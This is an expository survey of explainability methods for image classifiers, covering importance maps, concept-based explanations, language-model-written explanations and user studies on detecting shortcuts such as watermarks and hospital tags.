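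The study therefore gives no reason to expect better-localised maps from larger networks. It also can't show that larger networks use the right regions less often, or that their maps are less faithful. With scores this close to chance, the importance functions may have been too poor to reveal a difference. The networks may also have relied on other regions, or on small parts of the marked ones. Their accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. In the collapsed-lung task, most networks separated healthy from diseased lungs fairly well, although their maps hardly ever highlighted the diseased area. Rerunning the networks with that area removed would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

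### What importance values can't reveal

Even a map that satisfies every axiom of its method may not answer the user's question. In 2022, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about this for complete and linear methods, which include integrated gradients and exact Shapley values.

The user asks how the network responds to small changes in the image. For example, would the class score rise if one pixel became slightly brighter? The user has to answer from the importance values alone.

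**The method is complete.** Its values add up to the change in score from the baseline.

The method is linear, meaning that a pixel's value for a sum of functions is the sum of its values for the individual functions. This was the case in the three-pixel example, where each pixel received the whole change in its own term from the baseline.

The network could be any member of a rich family of functions, which must include some that bend a few times between the baseline and the image. ReLU networks can easily compute such functions.

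Two functions of one pixel are enough to show what follows. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Importance | If the pixel becomes slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output rises |
| 2x − 4 · max(0, x − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output falls |

The second function rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Completeness forces the importance to be 1 in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether a brighter pixel would raise the score. Changing the function between the baseline and the image can produce any importance value, whether or not a brighter pixel would raise the score at the image.

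Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of error rates. Suppose a user applies some rule to the importance values to guess whether a case is rising or falling. In the worst case, the share of rising cases the rule gets right and the share of falling cases it gets right add up to at most 100%. Random guessing does equally well. Someone who ignores the map and answers "rising" at random 70% of the time gets 70% of the rising cases and 30% of the falling ones right.

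In a search for shortcuts, an importance of zero for a watermark doesn't prove that the network ignores watermarks, since a fainter one might change the score. For example, suppose a network outputs 2x − 4 · max(0, x − 0.5) for a pixel with value x. The output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the pixel gets an importance of 0, even though the output is 1 at x = 0.5.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks in the family. If training rarely produces functions that mislead in this way, importance values could still be informative in practice. But someone would have to establish that through experiments on trained networks, because completeness and linearity can't guarantee it.

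The theorem does not apply to some questions. A complete method's importance values add up to the difference between the whole image's score and the baseline's. If each pixel acts separately, as in these examples, a pixel's importance value also gives the exact effect of returning that pixel to the baseline. The ordinary gradient, which is not complete, shows how the score responds to a very small change in brightness. It is 1 for the first function in the table and −2 for the second. A complete method can show this too if the baseline is so close to the image that the function is almost straight between them.

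For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the network again. One extra run shows whether covering a watermark lowers the score, and a few more show what happens when the watermark is fainter or in a different place. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask about the network and then querying it directly in this way. Testing one suspected region takes only a handful of runs, but testing every combination of many regions is impractical.

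## From the marked region to an explanation

A faithful importance map shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph that a network labels "Northern flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

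They also show maps for three portraits classified by a network that estimates age. All three mark the eyes. According to the researchers' fuller analysis, the network assigned "3 to 7" because of large irises and round eyes, "25 to 32" because more of the white of the eye was visible, and "over 60" because of heavy wrinkles.

The missing information disappears when a method adds things up. At each position in a feature map layer, every detector makes its own contribution to the class score. Class activation mapping adds the contributions of all detectors at a position. One can instead add each detector's contributions over all positions, but that loses the location. Suppose two networks give a photograph of a dog the same score of 6:

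| Detector | Network A, head | Network A, body | Network B, head | Network B, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fur | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In both networks, the head contributes 4, the body contributes 2, and each detector contributes 3 in total. Only the separate entries show that network B also found something like a floppy ear on the dog's body.

Getting from a map to an explanation therefore takes several steps:

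1. Locate the region that influenced the class score.
2. Identify what the network detected in it.
3. Check that this detection affected the score.
4. Describe it in words or show examples.

Importance functions mark the image regions that drive a network's classification. To explain what the network responds to in those regions, researchers have tried pictures of the detectors, concepts that a person defines in advance, and automatically generated text.

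### Adding pictures of the detectors

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combine importance values with feature visualization. For a given photograph, they sort the channels of a GoogLeNet layer by activation and show a generated picture of what each channel responds to. Many of the pictures resemble familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

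Multiplying a channel's activation by the gradient of the class score estimates how much the channel contributed to the label. In the article's main example, a floppy-ear detector helps GoogLeNet recognise a Labrador, and the detector's feature map shows where it found the ears. The same calculation between two hidden layers shows which simpler detectors contributed to the floppy-ear detector.

A layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations, far too many to examine one by one. The researchers therefore use matrix factorisation to reduce them to a few groups of channels and positions that are active together. Each photograph needs its own set of groups.

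They prefer pictures to words because a phrase like "floppy ear" would hide differences between detectors. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in how droopy or long the ears are and what surrounds them. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that readers often misinterpret the pictures.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is a demonstration, and the researchers call their interfaces speculative. They chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, though some still respond to mixtures. They trust importance values between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear, more than values traced back to the pixels.

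*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* offers a more measurable version of the same idea. The influence of unit j is the average gradient

χ_j = average over images x of ∂g/∂z_j

where z_j is the unit's activation. The user chooses the output g and the set of images. With a single image, the formula gives the ordinary gradient at that unit. With all images of a class, it finds units that matter for the class in general. The output g can also be the difference between two classes, so that a detector which supports both equally has no influence.

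The researchers tried this on VGG-16. For "sports car" alone, the two most influential channels in one layer responded to the wheel and the side of the car. For "sports car" rather than "convertible", the most influential channel responded to the car's hard top.

They then tested whether the network could recognise a class using only the most influential units. In a layer of 4,096 units, they kept these, set the rest to zero, and measured recall, the share of the class's images that the network still recognised. For comparison, they repeated the test with units chosen by average activation.

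| Class | Full network | Most influential units | Most active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The reduced networks made no false identifications, so the higher recall did not come from applying the label to everything. In some cases, keeping just 1% of the units, chosen by influence, was enough to match the full network, while choosing units by activation required keeping at least half the layer. An explanation that only lists what the network detected can therefore include features that had little influence on the classification.

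### Testing a concept that a person has in mind

Users often have a specific suspicion, for example that a network recognises zebras by their stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to test such suspicions. The user collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points from "random" towards "striped".

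The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the slope in that direction:

S = (gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

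Any set of pictures gives a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. So Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out "dotted" for zebras despite its high score. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and arms for dumbbells.

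Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result.

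They then showed 50 people importance maps from two of these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The participants got the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This shows that people may learn little from a map about the relative importance of two things they can both see. The participants did not see TCAV scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have understood those better.

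TCAV describes a whole class and produces no map. It counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score slightly gets the same result as one that raises every score a lot. It also measures sensitivity rather than how much the stripes in a particular photograph contributed.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add the location and the size of the contribution. They subtract the average activations of random pictures from those of the concept pictures, which gives each feature map k a weight p_k. The weighted sum of the feature maps is a concept map M, which shows where the network recognised the concept. This works like Grad-CAM, but with weights from the concept instead of the class. The concept's contribution to a class is

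Σ_ij M(i, j) · Σ_k p_k · IG_k(i, j)

where IG_k(i, j) is the integrated gradients value of feature map k at position (i, j), and M and p are on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two feature maps contribute 4 and 2 at a position where M is 1, and their concept weights are 1 and 0.5. The concept then gets 4 + 1 = 5 from that position. It gets nothing from positions where M is 0.

In one photograph, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. This is a much better explanation than a marked patch on the animal's side, because it suggests editing the photograph to give the ox a plain coat and running the network again.

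De Santis and colleagues tested the method on networks trained with coloured letter tags on 0% to 100% of the photographs. They then gave the networks photographs with the wrong tags, to see whether each classified by the tag or the object. The concept contributions closely matched the results, even for the network trained with tags on every photograph. That network had learned to classify a photograph as a zebra whenever the "C" and "T" tags were absent, and it ignored the "Z" tag. The method correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no importance, but it could not have revealed the actual rule, because for networks with several classes it counts only positive contributions from concepts that are present.

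The larger limitation is that someone must think of the right concept and collect pictures of it, so a user who doesn't suspect a watermark won't test for one.

### Following one detector back to the image

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, starts with the network's own detectors, so nobody has to guess a concept in advance. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) but lets relevance through only selected channels:

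R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_h z_hk) · δ_k · R_k

The switch δ_k is 1 for the selected channels of the layer and 0 for the others. If a "red spot" channel has a relevance of 2 and a "black eye" channel has a relevance of 1, selecting the first sends only its 2 units back to the image. This gives a separate map for each channel, and the map's total shows how much that channel contributed.

To show what a channel represents, the method finds other photographs in which that channel was most relevant to a class and crops them to the relevant part. For the flicker, the most important channels responded to the dotted texture of its feathers. Others responded to red spots and black eyes. The ordinary map had highlighted mainly the head, but the red-spot channel also responded to a strip of red in the tail. Names such as "red spots" are the researchers' subjective descriptions of the cropped examples.

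Choosing examples by relevance instead of activation can change the interpretation. Four channels of VGG-16 responded to buttons, and their activation maps looked similar for laptops and remote controls, but their relevance was quite different. Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

The researchers also took the third step, checking the effect on the score. In a photograph of a safe, the map marked a horizontal band with a watermark. Pictures chosen by activation suggested that the channels responsible detected white strokes, while pictures chosen by relevance showed written characters. After switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the researchers concluded that the watermark helped the network but did not decide the label. Through one of these channels, similar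 watermarks also counted as evidence for "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", but the channel had legitimate uses too, such as detecting a puma's whiskers. Deleting it to remove the shortcut could therefore make the network worse at recognizing other classes.

In a user study, participants had to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced the network. The researchers knew the answer because they had trained one network to use the border and another to ignore it.

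| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%. Those who saw concept relevance propagation gave the best answers but rated its explanations the least clear. The participants knew about the border in advance, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it themselves. Concept relevance propagation also inherits the properties of LRP, and Sixt and colleagues found that some LRP rules lose most of the information about the class on the way to the pixels. Any loss below the selected layer doesn't affect the totals for each channel, but it may affect the fine detail in the maps.

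### From influential units to sentences

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, built a pipeline that goes all the way to text. It explains the labels of ResNet-18, a small CNN, as follows:

1. LRP selects the 10 units that contributed most to the label.
2. MILAN, an existing program, finds the training images that excite each unit most and describes what they have in common in a short phrase.
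3. The pipeline divides each unit's activation map into a 3-by-3 grid and lists the cells where activation exceeds half its maximum.
4. It stores the label, phrases and positions in a structured record.
5. GPT-4, a language model, turns the record into a paragraph.

For a photograph of a lakeside, the text mentions water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom. GPT-4 writes the text from the record, so each statement should correspond to a unit that LRP selected.

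The researchers compared the pipeline with an image captioning system and with NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and explains its answers. Five experts and five non-experts rated the texts from 1 to 5. Other annotators covered either the parts of the image that a text mentioned or everything else. In another test, these annotators read the text and chose up to five units from a list of MILAN's phrases, and the researchers switched those units off.

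| Measure | Captioning | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 2.03 | 2.21 | 3.00 |
| Label changed when annotators covered the parts mentioned | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Label changed when only those parts remained (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Label changed when the chosen units were off | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The pipeline clearly identifies units that matter, but the comparison somewhat favors it. Its texts reuse MILAN's phrases, which makes the matching units easy to find in the list. They are also much longer than the other texts, so annotators may have covered more of the image. Switching off a unit tests whether LRP chose an important unit, not whether MILAN named it correctly. Switching off a mountain detector lowers the score even if MILAN calls it "volcanoes".

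The last step also introduces errors. Non-expert annotators who compared the texts with the records found invented information in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%. They judged 96% of the texts fluent but only 58% correct overall. The omissions were partly intentional, because the prompt asked for a readable summary.

### TEXTER, and the cat explained by cushions

Another approach uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that places pictures and phrases in the same mathematical space. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, translates a classifier's features for the whole image into this space and picks the closest phrases. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", it returned "cushions", which were prominent in the picture but not necessarily a reason for the label.

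Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, try to isolate the reasons first. Their method, TEXTER, uses integrated gradients to find the six units that contribute most to the class score, then generates an image that excites all six with MACO. For vision transformers, a sparse autoencoder separates the activations into clearer features before these steps. Finally, TEXTER translates the classifier's features for the generated image into CLIP's space and returns the three closest phrases from a list. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

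The list usually contains 130 phrases. One language model generates 100 of them from the class name, and another model generates the other 30 from the class name and the photograph.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifiers gave the generated images the original label. ResNet-50 did so for 92% of the images without the autoencoder and 83% with it. For a standard vision transformer, the autoencoder raised the figure from 11% to 99%. A picture of a typical cat would pass the same test, so these results show that the selected units represent the class, but not that they represent the evidence in this photograph.

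They then compared the phrases with those from Text-To-Concept and with random phrases from the same list. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. For the insertion and deletion tests, another program located the region of the photograph that each phrase described, and the researchers restored or removed that region.

| Measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with TEXTER's generated image | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
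| Match with the original photograph | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

TEXTER does best in the first comparison, but the standard is an image TEXTER itself produced. Text-To-Concept matches the original photographs better, as expected from a method that describes the whole image. The insertion and deletion tests are the most independent evidence. TEXTER did best in both on all five networks, but its insertion score was only 0.008 to 0.042 higher than that of random phrases.

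Even these tests don't fully check the words. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that the tests turn each phrase back into a region, so "cat body" and "striped pattern" may get nearly the same score. They also acknowledge that their main measures capture consistency of meaning, not causal faithfulness.

The cat example is therefore less conclusive than it looks. "Whisker spots" is a sensible reason for calling something a cat, but every phrase on the list is supposed to be plausible for the class or the photograph. If the classifier had learned from many pictures of cats on sofas, "cushions" might have been the correct answer. Covering the cushions and then the whisker spots would help to show which the classifier relied on. TEXTER's phrases can also go beyond the visible evidence. When a network labelled a water snake "stick insect", TEXTER's reasons for "water snake" included a "venomous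 look".

### How an early error ends up in a fluent sentence

Each later step in such a system uses the previous result without checking it. Suppose a network labels a photograph "horse" because of a watermark, but the importance map wrongly marks the horse's head. The naming step may correctly identify a mane there, and the language model may correctly write "a mane". The explanation of the network's decision is then false, although only the first step went wrong. If the map had wrongly marked the grass instead, the explanation would have described a shortcut that the network doesn't use.

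Small error rates also add up. If each of 10 units independently has a 90% chance of being named correctly, all 10 names are right only about 35% of the time. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that both LRP and MILAN sometimes make mistakes, which affect the final text.

A heatmap shows some of its weaknesses, such as blurred edges or scattered marks, but a sentence like "the model detected a mane" doesn't show whether the mark fit the mane closely or spread over half the picture. The language model will also write equally good prose whether the record is correct or not.

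A recent medical system shows how much can go wrong. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour with 96% accuracy. Their system turns an importance map into a mask of the supposed tumour, looks up the marked pixels in an atlas of the cerebral cortex, and stores the region names and percentages in a record. Grok 3, Mistral or LLaMA then writes a medical report from the record.

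The researchers compared the masks with the true tumour outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Grad-CAM++ had the highest average score at 0.384, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.248 and Score-CAM at 0.236. If a mask is the same size as the tumour, a score of 0.384 means that about 62% of the marked area is outside the tumour. Even these scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each scan using the true outline, which a doctor wouldn't have for a new patient.

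The atlas step can make matters worse because it ignores marked pixels that have no label in the atlas and calculates percentages from the rest. The pituitary gland is not part of the cortex, so a perfectly placed mask of a pituitary tumour should get no names. If part of the mask spills onto the cortex, the record contains only the names of the wrongly marked areas, and their percentages still add up to 100.

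The sample report, which Grok 3 wrote about a meningioma, mentions none of this uncertainty. It places 64.10% of the tumour in the front part of the cingulate gyrus and 32.46% in the insular cortex, then warns of impulsivity and problems with decision-making. It also states that the marked regions near the brain's surface fit the diagnosis, although Grok 3 worked from the record, not the scan.

Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports for variety of vocabulary, readability and coherence. These scores would not fall even if every brain region in a report were wrong. They also measured the error in the maps, but not how that error affects the accuracy of the reports. They say that radiologists have not yet assessed the reports and that factual errors remain possible.

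One way to test a finished sentence is to change the image. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automate this for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. Their procedure extracts the visual concepts from an explanation, removes them from the image by inpainting, and checks whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. On 120 questions, it found substantial gaps between what the explanations cited and what affected the answers. These models don't use importance maps, but the same test would work on a sentence from any of the pipelines above, because it requires only the image, the sentence and the classifier. The test depends on the quality of the inpainting.

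### Networks that compute with named concepts

All these methods are attempts to explain a network after training. Another approach makes named concepts part of the calculation. A concept bottleneck model first gives each concept a value, such as how "furry" the image is, and then calculates the class scores from those values alone. Most of these models don't record where in the image a concept was found.

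Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, keep the location. Their model, SALF-CBM, starts with an existing network and a list of concepts from a language model. To find out which concepts occur where, they draw a red circle at each position of a 7-by-7 grid on every training image, and CLIP measures how well each concept fits the circled area. A new layer then learns to produce similar concept maps from the network's own features. The model pools each map into a single value c_m, and the score for a class is

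S = Σ_m w_m c_m + constant

Each term is the exact contribution of one concept to the score, and its map shows where the concept appeared, so no separate importance function is needed to estimate the contribution or the location.

Users can also edit the maps. In one case, the model labelled a traffic light "parking meter". Its concept maps showed that it had misidentified the lights as street signs. Raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that area corrected the label.

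The drop in accuracy depends on how many concepts each class may use. The sparse version sets most of the weights to zero so that a person can read the reasons for predicting a class, while the dense version has no such restriction.

| Dataset | Original network | SALF-CBM, dense | SALF-CBM, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 76.70% | 76.21% | 74.35% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 48.56% | 49.38% | 46.73% |
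| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.26% | 75.32% |

Benou and Riklin Raviv emphasise that the model can be more accurate than the original network. The dense version is more accurate on two datasets, but this is little evidence that the concepts are sufficient. The ImageNet model has 4,741 concepts, while ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features before its final layer. The concept layer is linear, so with average pooling and no information lost, the dense version can calculate any score that an ordinary final layer could. The dense version loses accuracy on the bird dataset, where the model has 370 concepts for 512 features. The sparse version, which is the one people can read, loses a modest 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. On all three datasets, it was more accurate than an earlier sparse concept model without locations.

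The names still depend on CLIP. A still photograph can't show "the ability to change color", so that map must represent some visible pattern that CLIP associates with the phrase. In a study, 25 participants judged that SALF-CBM's concept names fitted its most strongly activating images better than automatically assigned names fitted the units of an ordinary ResNet-50. SALF-CBM also replaces the original network's final layer, so its explanations apply to the new model and can't show why the original network labelled a particular photograph as it did.

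## What people can do with importance maps

People mostly use importance maps to look for shortcuts or to decide whether to believe a prediction. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label but isn't part of the object being classified, such as a watermark that happens to appear on pictures of horses. Automatic tests of faithfulness can't show whether maps help with either task, because they don't involve people. Studies that test this with people have had less encouraging results than the best-known examples suggest.

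### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

The best-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it a bad classifier to test LIME, which estimates the importance of superpixels by hiding them in random combinations. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

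Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of a classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's maps for the same pictures.

| Students who | Before the maps | After the maps |
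|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but almost half of the students had already thought of the snow, and the two mistakes gave a strong hint. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without maps. The students also never judged a good classifier, so we can't tell whether maps would have made them suspicious of that one too.

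In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier, on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses well. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network used the horse and rider, while the older classifier used the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

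The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Finding such a tag by eye depends on looking at the right pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every picture of a class and sorts the maps into clusters, so that a person only has to inspect each cluster. For the older classifier's horses, it found four:

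- the horse and rider
- hurdles and other things that often appear around riders
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use padding as a shortcut for classifying aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand, perhaps because some importance at the edge of a single map is easy to dismiss as noise.

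There have been several similar cases with chest X-rays. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and class activation maps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers.

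The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from elsewhere. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Ranking patients by their hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues described the same problem in networks that detected COVID-19. Their maps marked text and other features outside the lungs, and the AUC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.70 on X-rays from other hospitals. In both studies, the drop in AUC at other hospitals was the stronger evidence that something was wrong, and the maps suggested a reason.

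Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (October 2026) describes a materials science study by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University. They compared two networks that estimate how much of a titanium alloy is in each of two crystal forms, using a diffractogram, a record of how the material scatters X-rays. Both networks had first learned from ordinary photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffractograms. The researchers then trained both on 250 real diffractograms.

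The two networks were about equally accurate, but attention maps and robustness tests showed that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second used the Bragg reflections, the part of the pattern that depends on the crystal structure. The researchers knew from physics where the evidence should be, so they could recognise when a map showed a network relying on the wrong features, without having to guess the shortcut in advance.

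### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

In the successful cases, someone noticed that the marked region was the wrong one. Two controlled studies tested how often people do this.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN on photographs in which they had placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The CNN classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background. They then compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

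Most of the maps therefore contained at least some information about the shortcut, but people made limited use of it. The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and importance maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

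| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People who saw integrated gradients gave the normal classifier and the one with the shortcut the same median rating. With the other two methods, the classifier with the shortcut got lower ratings, though some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on maps in a field where they can't judge the labels themselves.

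The second study is about shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut in the training images of one class. They also trained networks without a shortcut.

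The table shows how similar the maps were for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays, again on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the shortcut, image with a tag; and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with a tag; and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
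| Network with the shortcut and normal network, image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The scores in the first row are high, so the maps do mark a tag that the network relies on. But the scores in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also tend to mark a tag that the network ignores. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the tag-only map more closely (0.76) than the shortcut network's did (0.71). Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, which the measure treats as identical, but a marked tag is still weak evidence that the network uses it.

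The third row represents someone who happens to look only at images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person, although by their own rule of thumb, values below 0.4 mean that the maps look quite different. But a user usually has only one network, without a normal one to compare it with, and the map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. For the blurred background, none of the methods was reliable even when the blur was present. A map can mark the background without showing that the blur is what matters there.

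The researchers ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the class.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
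|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning were less enthusiastic about the network with the shortcut, but only participants who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected it. TCAV has an advantage in this comparison because someone has to name the shortcut before TCAV can test it.

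*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It measures how well explanations separate networks with a shortcut from networks without one. This is compatible with the user studies, because a computer can easily detect differences between two sets of maps even when a person who sees only one set notices nothing.

These experiments help explain why the snow was so easy to find. It filled a large part of the picture, it appeared in the pictures the students saw, and many of the students already suspected it. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue supports, because a map for another class may not show it.

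The number of images a person checks also matters. If a fifth of the pictures in a class have a tag, someone who looks at ten random ones has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one in a hundred has it, the chance is about 10%. This is a good reason to cluster the maps of a whole dataset, as SpRAy does.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Early user studies mostly tested whether a map made people trust the network. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers maps from two CNNs, VGG-16 and the older, less accurate AlexNet. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

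The workers picked the better network, but perhaps only because its maps looked better. Guided backpropagation roughly reconstructs the image, and it does so best when the filters are small. VGG-16 has much smaller filters in its first layer than AlexNet. A fairer test would include a pair in which the worse network produces the more attractive maps.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested trust in a similar way when they introduced Grad-CAM++. Thirteen people compared its maps with Grad-CAM's for 250 images and chose the one that better described the object. Grad-CAM++ won by 109.69 to 56.08, and the rest were judged about equal. The researchers call this strong evidence of greater trust, but the question was about the object, so the answers are better evidence of localisation than of trust.

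A more useful test is whether a map helps people notice that a prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered Grad-CAM and three kinds of network that produce their own explanations, either as heatmaps or by matching parts of the picture to parts of training images. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

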